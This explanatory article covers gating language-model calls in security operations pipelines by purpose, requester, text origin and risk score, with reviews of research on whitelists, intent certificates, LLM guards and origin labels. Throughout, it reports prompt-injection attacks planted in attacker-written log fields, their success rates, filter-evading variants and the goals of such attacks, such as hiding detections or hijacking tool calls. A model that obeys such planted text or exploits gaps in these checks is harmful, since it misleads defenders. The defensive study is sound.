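# Limiting when a language model may be called in a security pipeline: checks on purpose, input source and risk, and the record of refusals

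## The model's place in a security pipeline and the check before each call

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for intrusions and responds to them. It works at the end of a security pipeline, a chain of software that collects logs, raises alerts, sorts them and passes some on to analysts or automatic responses. Since ChatGPT launched in late 2022, security teams and their vendors have added large language models to this pipeline to summarise alerts, explain them and suggest what to do next. An invocation gate is ordinary code in front of such a model that decides before each call whether it may go ahead, and records the calls it refuses.

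### From log line to analyst

In an invented example, somebody outside a company tries to log in to one of its servers many times in a few minutes, using a new username each time. For every attempt, the server logs the time, the sender's address, the outcome and the username exactly as the visitor typed it. The log lines go to a SIEM (security information and event management system). *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes this system as central to a SOC because it both gathers the security data and raises the alerts. A detection rule counts the failed logins and raises an alert once the count passes a limit. A scoring program then gives the alert a risk score between 0 and 1. This alert gets 0.55, so it deserves some attention, though many such bursts turn out to be harmless.

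The next step is triage, in which tier 1 analysts decide which alerts deserve attention and which to close. They pass the harder cases to tier 2 for in-depth investigation, and tier 3 takes what tier 2 cannot resolve. Most alerts lead nowhere, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), so closing is the routine outcome, and a closed alert may never get a second look. The usual argument for bringing in a model is alert fatigue, in which analysts worn down by the volume of alerts start to miss things.

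*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) reviews 119 publications and reports on automated help with alerts and sorts them into filtering, triage, correlation and "generative augmentation". For the failed logins, a language model could summarise the burst in two sentences, explain what the detection rule counts, classify the alert as harmless or malicious, or propose a response such as blocking the sender's address. A reader misled by a poor summary can still open the log, but a wrong verdict can end the investigation.

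*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes one such triage call. The model receives the alert with its risk score and the rule that triggered it, some context (for a person, their role, team, usual working hours and whether they are on call) and the last 25 events, with long payloads cut at 400 characters. If the model answers "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, or 0.9 in one configuration, the alert closes. Other designs let the model search for evidence itself. The test environment in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* gives each system a single alert and has it query a live SIEM, so one alert can lead to a series of calls on text that nobody selected beforehand.

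### Why unrestricted calls cause trouble

The attacker wrote the usernames in the example. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that this is normal for security logs, because an attacker chooses the web addresses, browser identification, domain lookups and attempted usernames that the defender later stores. The attacker needs no extra step to deliver this text, since the logging system is designed to record hostile traffic. Once such a field enters a model's input, it sits beside the operator's instructions as plain text. Prompt injection is text that the model follows as an instruction although it should treat it as data. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests on one small model, some of this text led the model to label real attacks as harmless. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026), which presents a tool that runs model-written code over logs, also treats log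 content as possibly influenced by attackers.

Models also make mistakes when no attacker is involved. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), by Thurner, Jost and colleagues, a SOC manager reported that a model kept flagging the nightly backups. Large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft to anyone who doesn't know the backup schedule. A good explanation is little protection against such errors. An engineer in the same study observed that a model's written reasoning can be sound and its answer still wrong. Rieger and colleagues had eight general-purpose models set alert priorities and found low precision throughout.

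Log volume is another reason to limit calls. A security chief in the interviews said their organisation produces millions of logs a day, far too many to feed to a model. Each call takes time and usually money, so if every alert triggers a call, anyone who can trigger alerts can also lengthen the queue and increase the bill.

A call to an outside provider sends data out of the organisation. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyses a 2023 trial in which the security firm eSentire gave its analysts access to GPT-4. eSentire barred confidential data from the tool, and the provider agreed to delete data after 30 days and not to train on the queries. Practice elsewhere seems less strict. Of the 25 people Thurner and colleagues interviewed, all but one distrusted the model providers, yet 19 reported using commercial cloud models in their security operations centres (SOCs).

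### What practitioners accept, and what they want to keep fixed

That interview study is the closest look so far at where security staff would limit the use of language models. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner and colleagues held 25 interviews, averaging 79 minutes, with people from 17 organisations: seven analysts, nine security engineers, three red teamers (who attack their own side to find its weaknesses) and six managers or security chiefs. All had used language models before. Participants listed possible uses on a shared board, placed them on a grid of impact against feasibility, drew an ideal workflow and then had to argue against it.

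Fifteen uses came out of this. Writing incident reports and summarising threat intelligence (published information about attackers and their tools) ranked high on both impact and feasibility. Many people also valued help with unfamiliar material. One red teamer, who could not read a wireless controller's log unaided, had given a model the controller's manual and then the log. The group thought a triage tool would be feasible and useful, but a majority wanted it to assist an analyst rather than make the decisions. Most rejected using models for the core judgments of detection and incident analysis.

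About half of the participants could imagine a model that reads logs and raises alarms by itself, but they objected to the volume of logs and the element of chance. A red teamer said, "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms." A deterministic rule gives the same output for the same input, so an engineer can replay last month's logs through it, see which alerts fire and work out why one did not. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so two runs over the same log line may produce different ratings. Fixed rules also raise plenty of false alarms, but somebody can reproduce and repair those failures.

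The fear behind this is that an attack will be missed. An analyst can discard a false alarm in a few minutes, while an overlooked intrusion may do far more harm, and most participants worried that colleagues would gradually stop checking a model that is usually right. In almost every interview, participants gave over-reliance the highest of the five risk ratings. Not everyone agreed. One analyst thought acting late was the greater danger, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees already ran a model-based application that triages one type of login alert.

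These are perceptions, and the study did not test whether the models were as weak as participants thought. The participants volunteered, and 19 worked in the EU. Thurner and colleagues expect the complaints about model ability to become outdated sooner than those about missing data and poor organisation. That seems right, because models changed so much even during the interviews. The case for deterministic alarms depends less on model quality, because a better model can still give an answer that nobody can reproduce.

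*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found models mostly in a supporting role, rarely with full control from alert to response. The study coded 892 Reddit posts on security work, though nobody can verify who wrote them. Singh and colleagues studied 3,090 queries from 45 eSentire analysts over ten months. The analysts mostly asked the model to explain a command or other raw data, or to improve wording. According to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, only 4% of the requests were for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious. That figure calls for some caution because the analysts used a chat page that wasn't connected to the company's security systems, so the model had little to base a verdict on, and because the data end in March 2024.

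### The gate as a function

Each of the troubles above begins with a call, so one place to act is just before it. At that moment the pipeline can already know four things, and the gate is a function of them:

`gate(purpose, requester, origin, risk) → call, or refuse with a reason`

Purpose is the task the calling program gives the model. The requester is the program or person making the request, as identified by credentials. Origin is where the text came from, such as the company's own asset list or a field that a stranger filled in. Risk is the score the alert received before any model processed it. Researchers have studied these parts separately, but the combination is not an established standard.

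The function contains no language model, and the same four inputs always produce the same answer, which is what practitioners want from alarms. It also does not inspect the wording of the text. A guardrail does that, as a filter (often itself a model) that checks what goes into or comes out of a language model. When the gate refuses a request, the model never receives it, whereas a model that declines a request has already processed all of it, including the attacker's usernames.

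The gate should refuse any request that no rule covers. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle fail-safe defaults in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They argued that this makes mistakes safer and easier to notice. If an engineer leaves a legitimate purpose off a list of permissions, the system refuses the request and a colleague soon complains, whereas a dangerous purpose missing from a list of prohibitions gets through, and in normal use nobody notices. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems in companies, applies the same default to language model requests, with a decision of "Deny" when no policy statement matches.

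In a SOC, this default creates a problem that the 1975 argument does not cover, because somebody still has to handle the alert after a refused call. The analyst who feared delay more than error would count that as harm. A gate refusal must therefore never close an alert, and must instead send it to a person or a fixed rule. The same applies to a gate that fails closed, meaning that it refuses calls when the check itself breaks. At worst, such a failure could send every alert to the people on shift.

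A gate is also useless if programs can bypass it. Saltzer and Schroeder call the relevant rule complete mediation, which means that the system checks every access. They concluded that the system needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and that engineers should distrust any shortcut that reuses an earlier decision. Both conclusions apply directly here. An alert's score can rise as new events arrive, so a permission granted at 0.55 should not be reused for the same alert at 0.92.

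In practice, enforcing the rule depends on who holds the key to the model. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway between a company's programs and several model vendors. For each request, the gateway authenticates the caller, checks whether the caller may use the requested model, supplies the vendor's credential, and applies rate and spending limits before forwarding the request. If programs hold no vendor keys, they can reach the models only through the gateway. This provides part of an invocation gate, but the listed steps do not include a check on the request's purpose, the origin of its text or the risk of an alert.

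The pipeline's code cannot block every route to a language model. An assistant that a vendor has built into the SIEM may make its own calls. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that employees forwarded data to private email accounts to paste it into ChatGPT. Checks in the pipeline cannot detect this, so preventing it requires workplace rules and network controls.

### An example policy

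The policy below is an invention for illustration, and so is the alert. The thresholds come from no measurement.

| Input | What the policy lists | The failed-login alert |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | summarise an alert; explain a rule; draft a ticket | summarise an alert |
| Requester | triage service; analyst console | triage service |
| Origin of the text | the company's own records; text that an outsider may have written | both, since the attacker typed the usernames |
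| Risk score | low (below 0.3); middle (0.3 to below 0.9); high (0.9 and above) | 0.55, middle |

Giving a verdict on an alert and proposing a response, two jobs described earlier, are not among the listed purposes. The gate refuses both with the reason "purpose not listed", even though no rule mentions them. It also checks the requester, so it would refuse calls from a reporting script that someone connected but forgot to register.

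The failed logins are a harder case because the attacker wrote the usernames. The request passes the other checks: the triage service is a listed requester, a summary is a listed purpose, and the risk score of 0.55 falls in the middle band, where this policy permits calls. A strict origin rule refuses the call, gives "text from an outsider" as the reason and leaves the alert in the analyst's queue. The triage service could then try again with a count in place of the usernames, so that the request contains nothing the attacker wrote. The analyst would get a safer summary, but it couldn't mention that half the names belonged to real employees. A looser rule sends the usernames to the model and relies on it to treat them as data.

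## Limiting calls by purpose: the intent whitelist

The list of purposes in the example policy is an intent whitelist, meaning that programs may call the model only for those purposes. But the name of a purpose restricts very little by itself. If the triage service writes its own prompts, it can declare the purpose "summarise an alert" and then send a prompt asking whether to close the alert.

### What an entry must contain

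An entry therefore has to settle what happens once the gate accepts the name. For the failed logins it might look like this (another invented example):

```
purpose    summarise an alert
template   "summarise-alert", version 3
fields     rule name, number of attempts, start and end time, server name
answer     plain text, at most 300 characters
use        display to an analyst
```

The template is a prompt with gaps. The gate stores the template, and the calling program supplies only the values for the gaps. This makes a false label much less useful, because a program that declares a summary gets a summary, whatever its developer intended. An edited template should get a new version number and be reviewed again as a new entry, because a small change of wording can turn a request for a summary into a request for an opinion.

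The field list determines which values may fill the gaps. This entry leaves out usernames, so the model cannot read them even if the triage service sends them. A field called "notes" or "context" would undo the restriction, because a developer could put anything in it, including a second set of instructions.

Code can check the form of an answer, such as its length or whether it is one of three permitted words, but it cannot check the meaning in the same way. A summary limited to three hundred characters can still include "this looks harmless", which is in effect a verdict.

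The permitted use is the hardest part to enforce, because the gate makes its decision before the answer exists. A developer who needs verdicts but finds only summaries on the list can write a program that closes an alert whenever its summary contains the word "harmless". A written rule against this will not stop somebody in a hurry. Controlling where the answer goes helps more. The software that holds the model key can send the summary only to the analyst's screen, so the program that closes alerts never receives it.

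### An idea from databases

Database researchers met the same problem two decades ago while trying to protect customers' privacy. A shop may use an address to deliver a parcel but perhaps not to send advertising. Ordinary access control has trouble expressing this rule, because it records who may do what to which data, and the same clerk might handle both parcels and advertising. Byun, Bertino and Li (2004), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, made purpose part of the decision to grant access, and Byun and Li (2008) published a journal article under the same title. This work built on earlier research on "Hippocratic databases", which stored the permitted purposes alongside the data.

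In Byun and Li's model, each piece of data carries a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones. A piece can be a whole table, a column, a row or a single value. The purposes form a tree with general ones at the top, so that marketing, for instance, divides into direct marketing and third-party marketing. The database works out the permitted purposes as follows:

`permitted = (allowed purposes and all below them) − (prohibited purposes and all above or below them)`

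A customer record might allow every purpose except third-party marketing. The rule then permits administration, purchase, shipping and direct marketing. It blocks the broader purpose "marketing" because that includes third-party marketing, so a program that wants to send the shop's own advertising must give "direct marketing" as its purpose. A gate could apply the same rule to programs that state vague purposes. If the policy forbids verdicts, the gate should refuse a program that gives "alert handling" as its purpose, which includes verdicts, until the program names a narrower one.

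The tree is less suitable for the other half of the rule. Permission passes downwards, so if somebody later adds a job below a permitted heading, the system permits it without anyone having decided that it should. New uses for a language model are easy to think of, so a flat list, in which each use needs its own entry, seems safer.

Byun and Li also criticised P3P, a web standard that let sites publish how they handled personal data. They argued that it helped companies make promises but had no mechanism to enforce them. A purpose label that appears only in the log of model calls has the same weakness.

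Byun and Li's model still requires a way to determine the purpose of each request, which they call "not trivial". Their solution relies on the user's role, together with conditions on the role and the system. A database has little other evidence of why a clerk opens a record. Purpose is easier to determine at a gate, because most of its callers are programs, each written to do a particular job.

### Who states the purpose

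A developer can write the calling program's purpose into the source code as a constant, a value that stays the same while the program runs. An attacker can't change it by typing something into a login form, and would have to alter the program or steal its credentials.

Careless developers are the greater danger here. One may copy a working call from the summary feature, rewrite the prompt and forget to change the label, a mistake the stored template prevents. Another may write code that takes the purpose from the incoming request, which lets whoever writes the request choose the purpose. In *Countermind*, Schwarz (2025) proposes that the software receiving requests split each one into origin, metadata and payload before passing any of it to a model. A purpose stored in the metadata would then stay separate from the text. *Countermind* is a concept with an evaluation plan, so nobody knows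 yet how well it works.

Constants don't help with a chat box, where an analyst can ask for anything. A classifier, a program that sorts text into fixed categories, can infer the purpose from the question. But analysts paste log lines into their questions, and then part of the text being classified comes from the attacker. The developer sets the categories, how confident the classifier must be, and what happens to questions that fit no category. If the developer assigns those questions to the most common category, the whitelist no longer limits what analysts can ask.

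A language model can judge the question instead, and may cope better with unusual wording. But a model then reads the attacker's text before the gate has decided whether a model may read it. The judge's decisions can also vary from run to run, and a developer can change them without changing the whitelist, by editing the judge's prompt or accepting a new model version.

For many tasks in a SOC, a team can avoid both problems by using buttons. When an analyst clicks "explain this command", the console sends a fixed value and puts the command in a single field. Since the eSentire analysts mostly wanted raw data explained, a few buttons might cover much of their use. Unanticipated questions would still need free text, and two systems show how far a whitelist can handle such questions.

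### A certificate for each request

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a way to control what an agent may do for a particular request. An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a search, an export or a deletion. Its credentials often allow far more than the current request needs. If a user asks for a summary of this month's records, the agent may still be able to export the whole database, and a malicious instruction in one of those records could lead it to try.

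Zhu and Wang's server turns the request into a certificate, which records what the request justifies. The server builds it only from the authenticated user's message, so attachments, web pages, tool outputs and the model's own earlier answers cannot add to it. Rules, a classifier or a model assigns the message to fixed classes, including read, summarise, create, delete, export and unknown. The certificate also contains limits on which records, which dates and how many items, along with a confidence score and an expiry time, which is five minutes after issue in the published example.

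The server then hides every tool that the certificate does not justify. When the agent proposes a tool call, the server compares the call with the class and the bounds. It can carry the action out, hold it for review, ask the user to clarify or refuse. Throughout, one condition holds:

`permissions for this request ≤ permanent permissions of the application`

A certificate can remove permissions but never add them, so no classifier error can give the agent a tool that the permanent policy withholds. An error can still leave the agent with more permissions than the user's request calls for. Zhu and Wang therefore separate the guarantee that the agent stays within the permanent policy from the guarantee that it stays within the user's request, which depends on an accurate certificate.

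Accuracy was the weak point. Three open-weight models each wrote certificates for 55 invented requests. They chose the right class in 73% to 85% of cases, but got the resources right in only 18% to 58%. GPT-OSS-120B scored best on both counts, yet still marked 86% of the high-risk requests for immediate execution. On a different set of 176 requests, plain rules without a model found the right class 68% of the time and the right resources 90% of the time. The comparison is loose because Zhu and Wang wrote both the rules and the requests, but it suggests that code is good at identifying resources, which the models often got wrong.

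In the full test, the same models each worked through 34 invented tasks three times, for a total of 306 runs. Of these, 198 involved an attack or an ambiguous request. None ended in a completed unsafe action, but the system accepted 40 drafts that did not match the request. In 24, the kind of action was right but the amount was too large. In the other 16, a manipulated tool had led the agent to an action that looked like creating a normal record. None of the 40 drafts went any further, but each would have taken up a reviewer's time, and a tired reviewer might have approved some.

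The system completed none of the 108 harmless runs without review. Thirty-six ended as drafts for approval and 67 failed because the agent's tool call was malformed, so model errors explain part of the result. Zhu and Wang calculated that stricter checks on the bounds would have eliminated the 40 bad drafts in the recorded runs, but would also have cut the useful drafts from 36 to 15. They designed these checks after looking at the failures, so the trade-off looks better here than it would on new cases.

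The count of zero completed unsafe actions is also hard to credit to the certificates, because Zhu and Wang did not run the models with the older permission system alone. In a separate test without models, that system had let no unsafe action through either. The certificates did clearly hide tools in that test that the request did not require.

Certificates apply to the agent's tools, whereas an invocation gate applies to the call to the model. Certificates would also suit designs in which one alert leads to a series of model calls. The gate could issue a certificate for one alert, one server and one day of logs, and refuse further calls after ten minutes. Zhu and Wang also split compound requests. If a user wants to find duplicate records and delete one, the first certificate covers the search, and the server issues another for the deletion only after the user picks a record. In a SOC, permission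 to investigate the failed logins would likewise not include permission to propose a block. The weak spot would be the trusted message, which is the only text the server accepts as a source of authority. If the analyst pastes the attacker's log line into it, that text includes the attacker's words.

### A language model as the doorkeeper

Pawelek, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *LLMZ+*, use a language model to decide which messages to admit, an idea they took from firewalls that admit only listed traffic. They tested it on a financial company's chatbot, which helps customers log in and check a balance. A second language model, the guard, reads each message before the chatbot does. The message passes if the guard can interpret all of it and judges that it sounds like a natural customer-service conversation and concerns the company's business. A similar check covers the chatbot's replies.

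The guard gives each message a risk score from 0 to 10. Administrators set a threshold, and the system stops any message whose score reaches it and notifies a human operator. Pawelek and colleagues tried three sizes of Meta's Llama model on 71 messages, a mix of real customer messages and published jailbreaks (texts written to make a model ignore its rules). They scored each message several times and kept the highest score.

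The smallest guard, with 8 billion parameters, began to miss attacks at a threshold of 6 and let too many through at 9 and 10. Lower thresholds stopped more legitimate messages, and Pawelek and colleagues settled on 6 to 7 as the best compromise. The two larger guards, with 70 and 405 billion parameters, stopped no legitimate messages at thresholds from 1 to 5. When combined with a limit on message length, the 70-billion-parameter guard stopped all attacks and let all legitimate messages through at every threshold.

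The length limit may account for much of that perfect score, because jailbreaks tend to be long and customers' messages short. Pawelek and colleagues expect such a limit to block the vast majority of these attacks, but they give no result for the limit alone. The sample is also small. Even if all 71 messages had been attacks, a guard that misses 4% of attacks would have had about a one in twenty chance of catching them all. The attacks came from a public collection and were not written to get past this guard, but someone who knows the three criteria can try to meet them.

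*LLMZ+* is closer to a guardrail than to an invocation gate, because its guard is a language model that reads the message. It also depends on a narrow setting, and Pawelek and colleagues exclude general-purpose agents, whose users decide what each conversation is about. An analyst's console might be narrow enough. Log fields fit the method badly, because there is no natural conversation to compare them with. An attempted username, for example, is short, and it is hard to say what a normal wrong username looks like.

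### Where the check fails

False labels remain a problem wherever programs write their own prompts, which developers will often want so that they can improve a prompt without asking the gate's owner. The gate checks only that the label is on the list, so it allows a call labelled "summary" even if the prompt asks the model for a verdict. The log then records a summary, and somebody would have to read a sample of the prompts to notice the false label.

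An entry can also describe its purpose accurately and still be too broad. "Assist the analyst", with one free-text field, covers every question an analyst could ask, so the gate never refuses anything and its record looks flawless. Even a sensible category is not narrow enough by itself, as the 24 inflated drafts in Zhu and Wang's test show. The system correctly identified that the user wanted to create a record, but did not hold the agent to the amount. For a summary, the equivalent limits are the list of fields and the number of events that the model may read.

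Teams will be tempted to write broad entries because they would need many narrow ones. The fifteen uses that Thurner and colleagues collected would take sixty entries if each use needed a template for each of four kinds of alert, and every entry would need the same careful review. Pawelek and colleagues argue that a whitelist is less work than a list of known attacks, which needs constant updates. That is plausible while the business stays the same, but their smallest guard kept blocking customers who sent a social security number, a date or an address. They suggest a simple filter that lets such messages bypass the guard, which is reasonable, but every exception of this kind also creates a way around the check.

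If a new whitelist entry takes two weeks to get approved, developers will fit their work under an existing one. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025), a position paper from Purdue University and IBM Research, recommends that agent designers adopt principles including "psychological acceptability", which roughly means that a protection must be convenient enough for people to use it as intended. That is a reason to approve narrow whitelist entries quickly. Giving each entry an expiry date, as on Zhu and Wang's certificates, would help clear out entries that are no longer used.

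Even a short whitelist of narrow purposes cannot ensure that the model does the permitted work correctly. Explanations are a good test of this because they seem harmless as long as the model cannot affect the verdict. *CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) describes a phishing detector built on this principle. Fixed rules and the email's similarity to known phishing determine the verdict, and a language model then writes an explanation that cannot change it.

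In an audit by Hakim and colleagues, an annotator compared 260 sentences from the explanations of 60 emails with the stored evidence. The annotator judged that the evidence supported 69.2% of the sentences and contradicted 28.8%. Neither figure met the target the researchers had set in advance.

A later check showed that the annotator had made many of the errors. Of the 260 sentences, 213 only restated something the system had recorded, such as a similarity value or the presence of a sender record, so software could check them. All but one of these were true, but the annotator had marked 60 as contradicted. With these labels corrected, the evidence supported 92.7% of all 260 sentences and contradicted 6.2%.

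The other 47 sentences needed judgment, and the evidence supported only 61.7% of them. The sample is small, so the 95% interval is wide (46% to 77%), and the same annotator labeled these sentences. Most of the sentences that the evidence contradicted were about the urgency of the email or the type of attack. According to one explanation, the fixed rules had found the word "urgent", but the word appeared only in the subject line, which the urgency rule does not cover. Such a mistake may lead an analyst to trust a check that never took place or, if the analyst notices it, to doubt a correct verdict.

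Hakim and colleagues also wrote software that compares each claim with the stored evidence. In a test, it accepted none of 30 deliberately wrong explanations, while an older keyword checker had accepted five with invented similarity values. A whitelist entry for explanations could require such a check before the text reaches the analyst. The entry could also leave the recorded facts behind those 213 sentences to ordinary code, which can print them without calling a model. The model would then write only the claims that need judgment, where the audit found it least reliable.

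## Limiting calls by the source of the request and of the text

An intent whitelist limits what a program may ask the model to do, but not whose text the model reads while doing it. Source gating adds this limit by allowing or refusing a call based on who requests it and where the text came from. Checking one of these gives very little information about the other.

### A trusted sender and an untrusted author

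A gate that checks only the requester would pass a stranger's text to the model as if it were internal data. For example, when the triage service requests a summary of failed logins, it authenticates with a credential. The alert comes from the company's own SIEM, which got the log lines from the company's own server. The request, the alert and the logs can all be genuine, but the usernames in them are still whatever a stranger typed into the login form.

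An encrypted connection can still carry text written by an attacker. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which computers register over mutual TLS, where both sides prove their identity with certificates, and then send reports over an encrypted connection. The design still assumes that the reports may contain an attacker's text.

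Protecting the logs against tampering doesn't help either. *NLLog* (2026), which presents a tool for finding anomalies in logs, makes a "trusted-logging assumption" and offers no defence against attackers who can alter log contents. But an attacker who types text into a login form doesn't need to alter the logs, because the system records the text itself. Seymour's Salesforce poster at the security conference DEF CON 34, *Poisoning the SOC*, lists what attackers can gain from text planted this way: suppressed detections, decoy investigations, analyses that reach no conclusion, and tool calls of the attacker's choosing.

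The requester still matters, because it affects what happens to the answer. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* limits its tool to analysts querying logs the company has already collected, and leaves automatic analysis of untrusted live streams to other software. One of its arguments is that the analyst could read any hostile line that reaches the model. This is only partly reassuring, because people use such a tool on logs that are too long to read. But the analyst at least sees the answer before it leads to any action, so a gate could accept text from the analyst console that it would refuse from the triage service at night.

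### From labels to a decision

The gate first checks the requester's credential and looks up which purposes that requester may use. It then needs a label for every field in the request, based on who could have written the value. Code can usually assign this label from the log format alone, because a username field, for example, holds text the visitor wrote, whatever that text is. Guardrails check whether the value looks suspicious.

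Three labels are enough for the failed logins (the scheme is invented, like the alert):

| Field | Who determines the value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Rule name, server name | the company's engineers | internal |
| Number of attempts, start and end time | the attacker's behaviour, as counted by the company's software | fixed form |
| Sender's address | the sender's connection, recorded in a set format | fixed form |
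| Usernames | whoever fills in the login form | outsider text |

The middle label is for values that an outsider can influence but not write freely. An attacker can mislead an analyst about the size of an attack by raising the number of attempts from 40 to 400, but cannot put an instruction in that number.

Most requests mix several labels. The rule for combining them comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that tracks where data came from and restricts what it may affect. *SPA* (2026) traces the relevant part to Biba's integrity model, in which untrustworthy data should not influence actions that require trustworthy input. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply the idea to language model agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. Their labels have an order, and combined data gets the least upper bound of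 the labels of its parts, also called their join. With the three labels above, the rule is simple:

`internal < fixed form < outsider text`

`label(request) = least trusted label among its fields`

A request with only the rule name and the number of attempts therefore counts as fixed form, but adding a single username makes the whole request count as outsider text. The whole request is affected because the model reads all the fields together, and nobody can reliably tell afterwards which one shaped the answer. A field without a label should also count as outsider text, for the same reason that the gate refuses requests no rule covers.

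Origin labels must come from a source that attackers can't write to. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that manage computer networks and read tickets, logs and chat messages. In its design, an approval exists only if the separate change-management system has a record of it, even if a ticket describes one. Without a defence, three small open-weight models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attack runs. A check against the approval records let no unsafe actions through (the 95% interval reaches up to 1.58%). The check runs after the model has answered, and the result holds only if attackers can't alter the approval records. Origin labels need similar protection, so the software that first receives a log line should attach them, and the calling program should not be able to change them.

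Once the gate has the label, it can allow the call, remove a field and work out the label again for what remains, or reduce the permitted purposes. For example, it might allow a summary for the analyst's screen but not a draft ticket that other programs will read. If none of these options fits the policy, the gate refuses the call.

*StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) uses a similar sorting step for SOC work. The software records the channel and trust level of each piece of evidence and decides how to treat it before calling the model. The treatment depends on the task, so the software may remove text before a summary but keep it when the task is to collect suspicious addresses. StateFence always calls the model, however, so it shows how to prepare text for a model but not when to withhold the text altogether.

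### How labels get lost

Suppose the gate lets the usernames through, and the triage service saves the model's summary in the SIEM. The next day, another program fetches that summary as background for a new alert. The SIEM lists the triage service as the summary's author, so a simple gate labels it internal, although the attacker's text may have shaped every sentence. To prevent this, the summary must inherit the request's label, and the database that stores the summary needs a column for that label.

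When an analyst pastes three log lines into a ticket, the lines lose their source labels because the ticket system records the analyst as the author. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) treats tickets, runbooks (written procedures), on-call notes and chat transcripts as untrusted input, since they may be out of date, incomplete or malicious. Labelling every free-text ticket field as outsider text is the cautious policy, but it also withholds honest notes from the model, such as a colleague's remark that the burst of logins was a planned test. A tick box with the test's reference number could carry the same information as a fixed-form value.

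Copied words are easy to find by comparing texts. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, argue that tracking must also cover rewording, influence on the model's decisions, and memory that lasts from one session to the next. Influence is the hardest of these to detect. If a username written by an attacker leads the model to search a particular server, the next request may contain only that server's internal records, even though the attacker determined which server was searched. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such tracking methods, also concludes that influence can make behaviour unsafe even when the content looks harmless.

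In a test with 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, Cai and Wen's tool, NeuroTaint, found more of these connections than a baseline modelled on FIDES. It works offline, so it could help a team find where labels go missing, but it could not supply a label before a call.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses a problem with strict inheritance called "label explosion", in which labels accumulate until every piece of data carries all of them and they no longer distinguish anything. This would happen quickly in a SOC, because most investigations touch something an outsider wrote. The gate would then refuse nearly every call that draws on past work, and somebody would soon switch the check off. The paper considers labelling smaller parts of the text, and using more lenient labels for text with an authenticated author, such as signed documentation. For stored summaries, a simpler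 solution may be to save a few fixed-form values and a pointer to the original log lines, and leave the model's prose out of later requests. Each new request would then start from the original fields with their original labels.

### How often hostile log text changes the analysis

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, measured how well planted text works against models that summarise logs, triage alerts and investigate threats. They tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 were adversarial. The attacks aimed to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the output. They succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across the models, and up to 88.2%.

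Using three defences together (a filter on the input, a hardened prompt and a check on the output) cut successful attacks by 90.4%, leaving a success rate of 8.4%. An attacker can send as many login attempts as they like, and if each succeeded independently at that rate, ten would give a 58% chance of at least one success. Karanjai and colleagues also built an attack to evade filters that inspect each log entry on its own, and it worked 76.4% of the time. An origin label is harder to evade in this way because it doesn't depend on recognising hostile text.

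Pandey and Bhujang measured the defences separately, though only on GPT-4o mini and synthetic logs. They tested four kinds of planted text on three tasks, with 120 malicious entries in each condition. The table gives the share of malicious entries where the attack succeeded, averaged over the four kinds of text.

| Defence | Classify | Summarise | Recommend a response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
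| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Prompt marks fields as data | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Marking and a keyword filter | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Marking and restricted answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

The averages make the model look more resistant than it is, because they include two of the four kinds of text that rarely or never worked and that a competent attacker would not use. The most effective kind altered 96% of undefended summaries, and 38% when the model could only give restricted answers. In the undefended case, the summaries left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but almost never called it benign outright.

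Summaries were the easiest output to corrupt in these tests, which is a problem for the example policy because it permits summaries and refuses verdicts. A whitelist that treats summaries as low-risk therefore also needs an origin rule, at least when no fixed rule has already decided what happens to the alert.

Attack success rates vary widely between models and set-ups. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that read cloud logs and can run repair commands. When the prompt let them act, the share of planted commands carried out word for word was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. In *The blind sentinel* (Emerging Evaluations Project), attacks on a log summariser succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%) across five open models. A team could reasonably choose a more resistant model on such evidence, but dropping the origin rule as well would be rash, because the next model version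 may behave differently and attackers will have new text.

### Tracking the origin of single values

A single source label for a whole request doesn't show where each value in it came from. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) tracks the origin of each value that an agent puts into a tool call, such as the recipient of an email. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete a calendar event, but an attacker has planted text to make it email a colleague instead. The colleague's address is on the list of known recipients because other users have good reasons to write to her. A plain list would have to either allow the attack or block the legitimate emails too. Agent-Sentry blocks the call because the address came from untrusted content and the user never asked for an email.

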